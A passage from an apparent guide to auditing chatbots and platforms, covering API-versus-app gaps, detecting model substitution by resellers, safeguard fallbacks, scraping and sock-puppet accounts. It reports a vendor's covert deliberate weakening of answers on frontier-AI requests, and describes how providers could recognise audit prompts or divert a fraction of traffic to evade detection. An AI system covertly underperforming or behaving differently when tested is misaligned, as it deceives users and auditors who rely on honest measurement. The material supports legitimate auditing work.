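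Fourteen conversations per condition is a small sample. Judging by the standard errors, chance probably doesn't explain the GPT-4o gap but could explain the GPT-5 gap. The graders agreed only moderately, with correlations between their scores of 0.41 for individual behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals, but the main results held whichever grader's scores the researchers used.

Kirgis and colleagues sent their requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many vendors, which may also have affected their results. Scarso and colleagues had abandoned OpenRouter after seeing scores that differed by up to 10 points from those they got through the vendors' own APIs.

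Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with those of a mid-August test that used the same 14 opening messages. GPT-4o had hardly changed. GPT-5 had shown roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August, but by October it showed much more helpful than harmful behaviour. GPT-5 did the grading in this comparison, but a change in grading alone would probably have shifted GPT-4o's results too.

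The researchers had requested the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest, both times. OpenAI describes this name as pointing to whichever snapshot ChatGPT currently uses, so OpenAI never promised consistent behaviour. Auditors who don't test for model changes may publish a finding about behaviour that disappeared weeks earlier.

### Health advice and sensitive topics

ChatGPT and the API differed more in how they answered health questions than in the medical content of their answers. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions patients had posted online and submitted each three times to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, in ChatGPT and through the API.

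GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words in the app and 268 through the API. It asked the patient for more information in 76% of app answers and 54% of API answers. GPT-5.4 instead asked less often in the app (52%) than through the API (77%), so a correction for the gap between app and API measured on one version may fail on the next.

The medical content varied much less. Pu and colleagues listed the clinical concepts, such as diagnoses and tests, that each GPT-5.3 answer added to what the patient had written. Two answers to the same question shared about 65% of these concepts when they came from the same channel and 62% when they came from different channels. The web pages that GPT-5.4 cited overlapped far less, by 17 to 18% within a channel and 11% across channels. The websites those pages came from overlapped by 39% within a channel and 30% across channels.

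If legal advice follows the same pattern, the tenants' association could use the API to check whether answers mention the court deadline, but it would need to use the app to find out whether the chatbot asks what the landlord's letter said. That question could determine how useful the advice is to someone who has left out important facts.

Some parts of the product have no API version. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI extended across the United States in July 2026, can draw on a user's medical records and is meant to activate when someone asks about their own health. In the study, it activated for 42 of the 50 questions, and the other eight were about someone else's health. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require APIs that reproduce what consumers get.

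The evidence on content moderation is weaker than its headline suggests. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, sent 100 statements on subjects such as religion, politics and crime to Gemini and ChatGPT in October 2025. They concluded that the web versions consistently moderate more, meaning that they refuse, hedge or leave more out. How much more depends heavily on who judges the answers:

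| Judge | Gemini: web stricter / API stricter | ChatGPT: web stricter / API stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 / 4 | 3 / 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 / 9 | 18 / 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 / 6 | 78 / 5 |

Two of the researchers, working together, found a difference in only 14 of the 200 pairs of answers. Those 14 split 9 to 5, which could easily be luck. A separate classifier, which labelled each answer without seeing the other one in the pair, found more moderation on the web than through the API for ChatGPT, but less for Gemini. The setup also differed slightly, because the researchers gave the API their instruction as a system prompt but pasted it into the user's message on the web.

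Answer length, which can be measured without a judge, clearly differed. ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, while Gemini's were about a quarter shorter. Lipphardt and colleagues may be right about moderation, but their data are much better evidence of a difference in style than of a difference in what the public is allowed to read.

### Personalisation

All the studies so far used fresh conversations without memory, which leaves out much of what regular users experience. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste the same 13 prompts into their own accounts. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of API answers but only 35% of the answers users received. Users' answers varied more than API answers on all nine requests for recommendations.

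This comparison cannot show how much of the variety came from personalisation, because the users' answers also passed through every other layer of the app. A second experiment separated these effects better by using only the API. The researchers placed either a short profile of an imaginary user or somebody's past conversations before each of 514 knowledge questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with past conversations added gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten API runs without added context. The right answer to a factual question does not depend on who is asking, so at least some of this variation is error.

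Simulated profiles are a cheap but partial remedy. In the recommendation test, their results varied at least as much as those of real accounts, but that does not mean they received the same recommendations. For example, an auditor could invent a hundred tenants and get answers that vary as much as real tenants' answers do, but that few real tenants would receive.

Memory may also make a chatbot more agreeable. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots that remember their users, reports that they used more deferential and agreeable language with memory switched on. However, the prompt for that condition also told the model to act as the user's friend, which might encourage agreement by itself. A lawsuit cited by Pu and colleagues illustrates the possible harm. It alleges that ChatGPT adapted its health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the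 lung.

### What an API audit can still claim

An API audit gives direct evidence about products that other organisations build on the API. If a housing charity builds an advice bot this way and shares its system prompt and settings, the tenants' association can test almost the same system that the charity's visitors use. The hiring audits described earlier have the same strength, because an employer's screening software would probably also call a model through its API.

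Claims about the vendor's own app need more care when they rest on API results. A dangerous answer through the API is a good reason to try the same question in the app, where a filter might block the answer or a web search might correct it. A clean API result is less reassuring, because the app can behave worse. When the two people in a quarrel each gave their own account, Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both in about 27% of quarrels through the API and 56% in the app, so an auditor who tested only the API would have reported about half the app's rate.

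Differences between groups may carry over from the API to the app better than overall scores do. If the app makes advice worse by the same amount for fluent and halting writers, the gap between them stays the same. But some layers of the app could respond to the writing itself. For example, a router might send short, simple messages to a cheaper model, creating a gap that API tests would miss.

The association should therefore word its finding narrowly, saying that it tested the API and giving the model name, dates, system prompt, settings and any tools. It can then repeat some of its questions in the app to see whether the result holds there. If it repeats 100 questions and the app and API answers differ on a fifth of them, the 95% interval for the average difference would extend about 9 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a gap like Claude Haiku's 28 points, but not the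 3.4-point average that Wang and colleagues found. Volunteers would have to copy and paste about 660 questions to narrow the interval to 3.4 points either way.

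## Finding out which model answered

A tenants' association that tests a model through an API can identify it only by the name it put in its requests. The company that runs the API decides which weights that name refers to, and can change them without changing the name. An auditor who misses the change may attribute one model's answers to another, or publish results that average the two.

### One name, several models

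Providers deliberately change which model some names refer to. Kirgis and colleagues saw the two-month reversal under one such name, gpt-5-chat-latest. Other names include a date, as in claude-opus-4-1-20250805, an example from Anthropic's documentation.

In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew attention to unannounced model changes with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which tracked scores on questions with short, checkable answers. Such scores can miss changes in the long answers that people mostly ask chatbots for. The software around a model changes too. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, recalls developers complaining earlier that year that quiet changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had made it worse.

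Companies also withdraw endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company). The hosting company Anyscale withdrew its public Llama endpoints in August 2024, soon after researchers had sampled them for an audit. Nobody can now repeat that part of the audit or check whether Anyscale's service had a fault.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so many companies can sell access to the same model, and each has a reason to cut its costs. The usual way is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16. The compressed model is cheaper to run, but it answers slightly differently and sometimes worse. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models and found that only two disclosed any technique that would alter the answers.

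Resellers of closed models have a stronger temptation to substitute a cheaper model. They pass a customer's request to a model hosted elsewhere and return the answer, so the customer never deals with the vendor. In March 2026, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026, *KBF*) recorded prices per million input tokens of $5.00 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. A reseller that charged for the first and served the second would save 99% of the input cost.

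### Requests that safeguards pass to another model

A vendor may also switch models openly, for safety. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its answers). Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered those requests. Anthropic promised to tell users each time this happened, and said it affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

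What a user learns depends on the channel, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and its current help pages:

| Channel | What happens to a flagged request | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chat apps | An Opus model answers instead | A notice of the switch, and a label naming the model that answered |
| API, default settings | The API blocks the request | A refusal, usually with the policy area that triggered it |
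| API, with fallback switched on | Another Claude model answers, if one is available for that kind of request | The name of the model that answered, and a marker at the handover |

A switch to another model can continue after the question that caused it. In the apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. With fallback on, the API may send later turns straight to the second model for about an hour. Those turns have no handover marker, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, though each response still includes the model's name. An auditor therefore has to save the model name from every response.

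The rate in an audit of one subject can be far from the 5% average. The classifiers cover toxicology, so tenants' questions about toxic mould might trigger them far more often than questions about court dates. Suppose Fable gives bad advice on 2% of mould questions and Opus on 6%, and a quarter of the questions go to Opus. The audit will measure a rate of 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% = 3%, which is the rate users get but not the rate for either model. In a matched-pair test, the auditor must also check that both halves of a pair reached the same model, or a difference between the models will look like a difference in how one model treats two groups of people. The classifiers also read memory, files and search results, so something other than the tenant's own words may trigger them.

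The requests that trigger a downgrade also change over time. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade in launch week, but a later attempt got a normal answer. The fallback model has changed too. Anthropic says in a post on its biology safeguards that flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. Some published scores already mix models. *Behold Mythos!* reports a benchmark ranking for Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". Testing tools have begun to adapt. Evaluation software from UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, lets users choose the fallback models and see the details of refusals.

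One safeguard at launch gave users no notice. When a request appeared to concern the development of frontier AI models, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. Goldman reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor sending a random sample of ordinary requests would have needed about 10,000 for a 95% chance of including one affected request, and nothing in the response would have identified it as affected. Outsiders learned of the practice from a paragraph in Anthropic's 319-page system card.

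Researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and said these requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 like the others. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner. That is a real engineering constraint, but any auditor who tested those subjects in the first days unknowingly measured deliberately weakened answers.

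### Comparing two sets of answers

If the response doesn't reveal a substitution, an auditor can look for one in the answers. Gao and colleagues call their method model equality testing. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to a trusted reference and to the suspect API, using identical settings, and asks whether both sets of answers could have come from one distribution. They measure the distance with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

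distance = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 × E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers from the reference, q and q′ are two from the API, k scores how similar two answers to the same prompt are, and E is the average over pairs. If the two sources are the same, answers from different sources are as similar as answers from the same source, so the distance is about zero.

Suppose the auditor asks which single document a tenant should bring to court, and counts two answers as similar (k = 1) only if they are identical. The reference says "lease" 8 times out of 10 and "receipt" twice. The API says "lease" 4 times and "receipt" 6 times. Of the 90 ordered pairs of different reference answers, 58 match, or 0.644. For the API the figure is 42 out of 90, or 0.467. Between the two sources, 44 of the 100 pairs match. So:

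distance = 0.644 + 0.467 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.231

To judge whether 0.231 is large, the auditor pools the 20 answers, splits them at random into two new groups of ten and calculates the distance again. Any distance between these groups is due to chance. The auditor repeats this many times, a procedure called a permutation test. About 17% of the random splits produce a distance at least as large as the real one, so the auditor has no good evidence of a substitution. With 20 answers from each source in the same proportions, that share falls to 2.2%, below the usual 5% threshold.

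Exact matching suits short answers, and *AgentProv* (2026) uses it to compare which tools an AI agent chooses. Two long answers are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues instead count the positions at which both have the same character or token. In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test typically caught 77% of quantized or watermarked models. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made.)

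They then tested 31 commercial Llama endpoints in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11. The test allowed for two legitimate levels of precision, and they flagged an endpoint only if the test rejected it in at least half of ten repeated samples, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the flags. Some differences were as large as those between separate models. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B, for example, was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and so did Azure's and Deepinfra's.

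Two endpoints can have different output distributions without one giving worse answers. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two endpoints' distributions explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. An auditor who finds a large distance still has to test whether the advice got worse.

### Ranking one answer against many

Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual, and a dishonest provider might notice it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt to the API only once and use ordinary questions from real ChatGPT conversations. The auditor instead runs a trusted copy of the model on their own computer and generates 100 answers to each prompt there.

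The trusted copy then scores all 101 answers. At each position in a text, a language model ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer, so an answer full of surprising choices scores high. The auditor finds where the API's answer falls among the 100:

percentile = (number of reference answers with lower scores + U × number of ties) / 100

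U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API runs the same model, its answer is one more draw from the same source, so it is equally likely to land at any percentile. Over many prompts, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch together, the API is serving something else.

The Cramér–von Mises test measures the bunching. The auditor sorts the n percentiles from lowest to highest, writes r₁ for the lowest, r₂ for the next and so on, and compares each with its ideal position:

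ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

With five prompts, the ideal positions are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the API's percentiles were 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, ω² would be 0.469. An API running the reference model would exceed that value less than 5% of the time. The high percentiles would mean that the API's answers were less predictable under the reference model than that model's own answers usually are. A real audit would use more prompts. Zhu and colleagues used 100.

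The test did better than model equality testing against most 4-bit versions, and it reliably detected hidden instructions to ignore safety rules. It failed on 8-bit versions of two of the three models, Gemma and Mistral, flagging them about as often as it would flag the genuine model. *DiFR* (2025) points out that the test needs the reference model's internal probabilities, so an auditor cannot use it on ChatGPT or Claude, whose weights are not public.

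### Fingerprints at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues wanted a test that would work on closed models and wouldn't be affected by harmless differences in how a reseller runs them, so they use questions about obscure facts. The useful questions are harder than the boiling point of water, which nearly every good model gets right, but easier than the boiling points of the most obscure compounds, which no model reliably gets right. One model keeps giving the same answer to these questions while others give different ones. For instance, GPT-5.4 consistently puts the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane at 126°C. The answer doesn't have to be right, because the auditor checks only whether the model being tested gives the same one.

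The auditor first prompts the vendor's official API for obscure facts with numerical answers, asks for each fact again under different settings, and keeps those whose answers stay stable. The auditor can also drop facts for which a cheap model gives the same answer. Next, the auditor puts the remaining questions to the official API once more to measure how often its answers change, and calculates a cautious upper limit on that rate. Finally, the auditor puts the questions to the reseller and tests whether its answers differ from the official ones more often than that limit.

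For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers kept 224 questions, and the official model gave inconsistent answers to 3 of them (1.3%). This puts the 99% upper limit on its true rate of inconsistency at about 4.4%. One reseller's answers differed from the official model's on about 12 questions (5.4%). A genuine model with a true rate of 4.4% would differ on at least that many nearly 30% of the time, so the test did not flag this reseller. Another reseller's answers differed on about 30 questions (13.4%), far too many to attribute to chance.

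In controlled trials with 16 models, the method detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was in the same price tier or a cheaper one, and it flagged none of the 16 genuine models. Testing Claude Opus 4.6 cost $0.24. In the field study, the method flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. Six of the flagged endpoints were sold as Claude and one as GLM-4.7. If every reseller had been honest and exactly at its limit, 28 tests would have produced 1.4 flags on average.

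The number is somewhat uncertain because two of the seven flags were close to the decision threshold. At the other extreme, one platform's "Claude Opus 4.6" answered 47.9% of the questions differently from the real model, whose own answers vary on 4.3%. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged five of the lower-priced versions but only one of the higher-priced ones. That pattern is consistent with substitution to save money but does not prove it. Fang and colleagues, who did not name the platforms, say that establishing the cause of a flag would take independent evidence.

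### Missed substitutions and false accusations

All three methods compare a suspect model with a reference, and for a closed model the best reference an outsider can get is the vendor's own API. An auditor can use it to catch a reseller that substitutes a different model. But if the vendor itself serves a compressed model, or one that differs from the model it described in its safety documents, the reference has the same defect and the comparison won't detect it.

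Substitution is also harder to detect when a provider diverts only some requests. If it sends a random share s of them to another model, the distance in Gao and colleagues' formula shrinks to s² times its full size, so diverting a fifth of the traffic leaves only 4% of the distance. Fang and colleagues simulated partial substitution for their own method, asking every question twice. They could detect it 95% of the time only when the cheap model answered at least 15% to 34% of requests, or 22% to 55% when the substitute was similar in quality to the original. A reseller could therefore divert a tenth of its traffic with little risk of being caught.

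Harmless differences can cause false alarms. Zhu and colleagues ran identical models on two types of graphics card, and model equality testing flagged one of them in 14% of trials, when 5% would be normal. It also flagged a Mistral endpoint every time because the provider's software dropped a space at the start of each answer. Once they restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

Settings matter more than hardware. When Fang and colleagues varied the system prompt, temperature and background documents without changing the model, model equality testing raised an alarm in 29 of 30 trials and their own method in none. Although they were comparing their own method with a rival they had adapted, the result makes sense, because model equality testing detects any change in the answers, and new instructions change them. The alarm is correct if an auditor wants to know whether a service still behaves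 as it did last month, and becomes a false accusation only if the auditor concludes that the provider swapped the model.

The fingerprints avoid many of those false alarms but don't detect compression. None of nine quantized endpoints triggered the standard test, so a reseller can pass it while serving a cheaper, compressed version. Instructions can also cause a false alarm. When the researchers told a genuine Kimi K2 model to give approximate answers, its mismatch rate rose to 20%, enough for a flag. If an honest reseller of Fable switched on fallback, safeguards might send chemistry questions to Opus, and the wrong answers would look like fraud.

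Reference fingerprints also become outdated. All 16 of Fang and colleagues' fingerprints still worked after seven weeks, but at nine weeks the disagreement between one large Qwen model's new and earlier answers had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%. For GLM-5, it had risen from 4.2% to 16.5% by September, about six months after the first tests. An auditor who relied on either old fingerprint could wrongly accuse a reseller of substituting another model when the official model had changed. Auditors can avoid this by retesting the official API on the same day they test the reseller's.

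A provider that recognises a test can answer it with the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. Repeated prompts are the easiest to spot. The rank-based test uses natural questions, but Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows how it works. Fang and colleagues can generate new questions and reword them as ordinary requests, and in a small trial the reworded versions still detected all ten substitutions. They acknowledge that the method offers no guarantee against a reseller that can recognise every test question. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence when a provider has a motive to cheat than when it might only have misconfigured its servers.

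### Dated snapshots and archived answers

Auditors can prevent some of these problems by requesting a dated snapshot when the vendor offers one. If the vendor keeps serving the same weights under that name, other researchers can rerun the audit on them, and a changed result is less likely to come from an update. But a dated name does not guarantee the same hardware, safety filters or numerical precision, and it does not show which version the chat app uses. Auditors can also use the snapshot only until the vendor retires it.

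Archived answers last longer, so the association could choose 25 questions about evictions and ask each ten times at the start of its audit. It could then repeat all 250 queries halfway through and at the end. At the prices considered earlier, each round would cost between $0.25 and $25. Gao and colleagues designed their test to accept an earlier sample from the same API as the reference, so comparing the rounds would reveal many changes even in a closed model. The association should save the complete responses, with dates, settings and the name of the model that answered, because it cannot tell from the text alone whether a safeguard was triggered.

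Frequent checks need a stricter significance threshold, as does any audit that makes many comparisons. At the 0.1% level, a year of weekly tests has about a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, but the association would need more answers to detect a small change.

An archive also lets others regrade the old answers, which is useful if the vendor disputes the scoring. But it contains only answers to questions someone has already asked. If the association learns next year that the chatbot had been misreading notices written in Welsh, and the vendor has retired the model, the association can search its saved answers but can no longer test the model on Welsh notices.

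## Scraping and sock puppet accounts

An archive of API answers does not record what tenants read in the app. Volunteers can copy questions into the app by hand, but collecting a large sample usually requires scraping. Scraping also suits search pages, video feeds and advertisements, where the auditor wants to know what the vendor chose to show.

### How a program collects what a product displays

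The simplest scraper requests a web page, receives its HTML (the code from which a browser builds what the user sees) and searches it for the parts the auditor wants. Many pages load most of their content only as the user scrolls, so auditors often use a program that operates an ordinary browser instead. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, automated Firefox with its language set to Kyrgyz. The program opened the homepage, searched for terms, watched videos and stored every recommendation in a database. Each run began in a fresh, isolated browser so that the videos watched in one run could not influence the recommendations in the next.

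A program can also read the data that the vendor's server sends to the device. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) extracted the identifiers of recommended videos from TikTok's responses. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), which used sock puppets to check vendors' research APIs, saved each response in full. This method avoids mistakes in reading the screen, but a response may contain material that the user never sees.

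The scraper should store the time, account, location, language and position on the page with each item, because the auditor cannot reload a past feed. It should also keep the original page, so that the auditor can extract the data again if the scraper misread it.

A plain scrape records what a product displayed under one set of conditions, which is enough when everybody can see the same thing. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) collected Reddit's feed of popular posts for 11 months without sock puppets, because the feed is open to everyone.

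### A scrape of Google's health answers

Google often places two kinds of direct answer above its search results. An AI Overview is a summary that a language model writes from several web pages, while a Featured Snippet is a passage extracted from a web page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined both for questions about pregnancy and baby care. On 8 and 9 April 2025, the researchers' program sent Google 1,508 questions from a New York internet address, without logging in, and saved the results pages.

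AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions and Featured Snippets for 32.5%. Both appeared on 322 pages, and human annotators judged that the two answers were inconsistent on about a third of those:

| Type of inconsistency | Share of the 322 pages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 1.8% | One answer calls feta unsafe in pregnancy and the other lists it as safe |
| Different numbers | 18.7% | Baby acne clears up within "weeks or months", or within days to a couple of weeks |
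| Other mismatch | 11.8% | One answer says which kinds of ice cream are safe in pregnancy and the other gives general advice about diet |

Direct contradictions, the most alarming kind, therefore appeared on only about six pages. The overall rate also depends on the mix of questions, which the researchers balanced by type instead of matching to real search traffic. For "when" questions, the two answers gave different numbers in 57.4% of cases.

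Only 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of Featured Snippets suggested consulting a health professional. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed standard for which questions need that advice.

They also found that Google had hidden 157 AI Overviews from users but left them in the pages' code. A scraper that didn't check for this would have counted AI Overviews for 95% of questions instead of 84%. The hidden answers were worse. They often contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material, and 16% had low relevance, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. Outsiders can rarely compare what a filter removes with what it lets through.

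The study is good evidence of what a logged-out user in New York would have seen on those two days. It cannot show whether Google would answer a logged-in teenager differently, because the researchers did not vary the user.

### Twin accounts and a third that differs

Sock puppet accounts, like the matched testers in the housing studies, can support causal claims because the auditor can vary one user attribute and hold the others fixed.

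Two identical accounts can still get different results because a search engine updates its index, its data centres may hold different versions of that index, and the vendor may be running an A/B test, an experiment that gives some users a different version of the product. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) therefore added a duplicate account to each experiment in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*. To test gender, for example, they used one male account, one marked "other" and two identical female ones, and measured the background noise by comparing the results of the two female accounts.

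Suppose the tenants' association suspects that a search engine treats older tenants differently. It creates accounts A and B, which both give their age as 30, and account C, which gives it as 70. The accounts match in every other respect and make the same 100 searches about evictions at the same moments from the same place. The association then compares the first ten results of each search:

| Accounts compared | Results that differ |
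|---|---|
| A and B, the twins | 12% |
| A and C | 19% |
| B and C | 21% |

C differs from the twins by 20% on average, so:

effect of stated age = 20% − 12% = 8 percentage points

Without the second twin, the association would have blamed age for the whole 20%.

Three accounts are not enough, though. If the vendor had put account C into an A/B test, all 100 of its searches might be affected, and the association could run another thousand without detecting the mistake. The association needs more sets of three accounts, with the stated ages assigned at random. If ten sets gave an average effect of 8 points with a standard deviation of 9, the standard error would be 9/√10 = 2.8 points, and the 95% interval would run from about 1.6 to 14.4 points.

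This measure shows that the results differ, but not whether older tenants get worse ones. To test that, the association could calculate the share of results that link to free legal help. If the share is 40% for one twin, 42% for the other and 30% for account C, the older user's share is 11 points below the twins' average, while the twins differ by 2 points.

Hannák and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to get the 11.7% figure for personalisation on Google in the early study of search. They compared the results of real users with those of fresh control accounts, then subtracted how much the controls differed from each other. When they varied the features of their own accounts, including stated age and gender, only being logged in and the location of the IP address had a measurable effect.

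### Twin designs on social media

Social media feeds are much noisier than search results. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) compared the hashtags on videos shown to two accounts that behaved identically in the same location. The average overlap was only about 10%. An auditor who compared one account of each kind could easily mistake that noise for discrimination.

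Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used pairs of TikTok accounts to test a European ban on showing children advertisements based on profiling. Each pair had a minor's account and an adult's account with the same interest, gender and location. Over ten days, three pairs received 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 contained advertising. Advertisements that companies had paid TikTok to show did not appear to follow the minors' interests. Promotional videos outside TikTok's advertising system did follow the minors' interests, five to eight times as strongly as paid advertisements followed the adults' interests.

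The recommender may have favoured any video on a minor's favourite topic, including promotional ones. That would still support the researchers' complaint that the law's definition of an advertisement leaves out such videos. But the audit used only six accounts, so even with thousands of videos, the size of the difference could change considerably with more pairs.

A much larger experiment shows how an average can hide differences between users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) created 14 fictional people and had GPT-4o decide which posts on X each one would like, ignore or follow up. They planned 80 accounts per person, all with the same instructions. A quarter kept the original profile, and the others signalled a different age, gender or location.

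Averaged over all 14 people, these signals made little difference. For individual people, about twice as many effects were statistically significant as chance alone would produce, and the same change could increase a type of content for one person and reduce it for another. X may therefore respond to age or gender in ways that cancel out on average. But about half of the significant effects could be due to chance, and this experiment can't identify which ones.

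### Amazon's chatbot and English dialects

An auditor can also vary how the user writes. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They took 30 questions from Amazon's own announcements about Rufus and used software based on linguists' records to rewrite them in five dialects: African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. Including the original, there were six versions of each question. They made each version progressively less formal by removing capitals and punctuation and adding typing errors, which gave four levels of formality and 30 × 6 × 4 = 720 prompts.

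The researchers typed all the prompts into Amazon's mobile app by hand, using one new account and clearing the chat history each time. This was slower than scraping, but it tested the whole product, including its access to Amazon's catalogue. A repeated prompt consistently produced the same response, so noise was a much smaller problem than on TikTok.

Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the original prompts. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" When a question about a specific product left out the verb, Rufus failed 25 times out of 36 (69%), usually by searching for other products, compared with 6 times out of 108 (6%) when the question included it.

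The gap is too large to be due to chance wording in a few prompts, but all 144 prompts were versions of six product questions, so the percentages could be quite different for other products. The result also concerns text written by software, not people. Harvey and colleagues call it evidence of bias against writing in these dialects, which is a narrower claim than bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans.

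This is a useful warning for the tenants' association because learners of English often leave out the same verb. A chatbot that misreads "my landlord angry, this notice legal?" could give poor advice without detecting anything about the writer.

Harvey and colleagues also tried a faster method, imitating Rufus with GPT-4o-mini and a system prompt that someone had published as Amazon's. The imitation's responses matched Rufus's more than 90% of the time in whether they expressed uncertainty. But two chatbots that rarely expressed uncertainty would match that often anyway. The imitation also had no product catalogue, so the researchers could not check whether it gave the same wrong answers.

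### Profiles without a past

A new sock puppet account lacks the years of searches, purchases and messages that a vendor may use to personalise a real user's account. In the study of Google search, the real users' queries all passed through the researchers' server and appeared to come from one IP address, yet Google still gave some users results for shops in other places. Google had probably used information it already held about those users.

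Auditors can give a sock puppet account a short browsing history. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes puppets that start with an empty browser, watch a sports video and record YouTube's recommendations. The puppets then visit 20 news articles and record the recommendations again. Comparing the two sets shows how a short burst of reading affects recommendations, but not how years of reading would affect them.

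The audit of TikTok's comment sections used ten accounts trained on left-leaning videos, ten trained on right-leaning ones and five with no history. The researchers then checked whether TikTok's recommendations matched each account's intended politics, retrained those that failed and excluded any that failed again. This confirmed that the training had worked, but it also limits the results to users whose recommendations match their politics.

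A platform may not register some of a puppet's actions. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request the records TikTok held on their accounts. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but most accounts' likes and follows were missing. The same was true of genuine accounts used only through the website. These gaps complicate the study's main finding, that watching a video now affects recommendations more than following its creator. An audit from about three years earlier found the opposite. The difference may mean that TikTok changed its system, or that it ignored the puppets' follows.

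Location causes similar problems. Hu and colleagues repeated part of their work in five American cities and found no significant differences, but location strongly affected the TikTok feeds. Mosnar and colleagues also found that some of the proxy servers they had rented to place accounts in particular countries were actually elsewhere. The YouTube audit in Kyrgyzstan avoided this problem by using computers physically in the country.

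Undisclosed A/B tests are harder to deal with. Wang and colleagues rotated their chatbot questions among several accounts with the same subscription, but could not rule out that vendors had assigned some accounts or requests to different versions. Randomly assigning many accounts to the groups being compared spreads such differences across the groups, but does not reveal what the vendor was testing.

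### Redesigns, rate limits and bans

A scraper depends on the layout of the page, which the vendor can change at any time. TikTok's page structure changed several times during the replication and differed between countries, and the whole project took about nine person-months. A crash alerts the auditor to a problem, but if Google renamed the part of the page that holds AI Overviews, a scraper might keep running and record that none had appeared. Auditors should therefore compare a random sample of saved records with the pages, and investigate any sudden drop in the recorded counts.

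Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can make in a given time, slow the work. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 questions every three hours and paused for two hours whenever they reached a vendor's limit. At that pace, 10,000 questions take more than eight days, and the product may change in that time. The order of the questions also matters, because if the association asked all its fluent questions first, a limit would mostly remove the halting ones.

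Bot detection can distort a sample more seriously. In the TikTok replication, TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of data collection and 15 more afterwards. Most of those 15 had only watched videos, without liking or following anything. Accounts in Italy disappeared so quickly that the researchers dropped the country. TikTok also flagged the German account, which completed fewer sessions, and this may explain why its feed looked unusually similar to the American ones.

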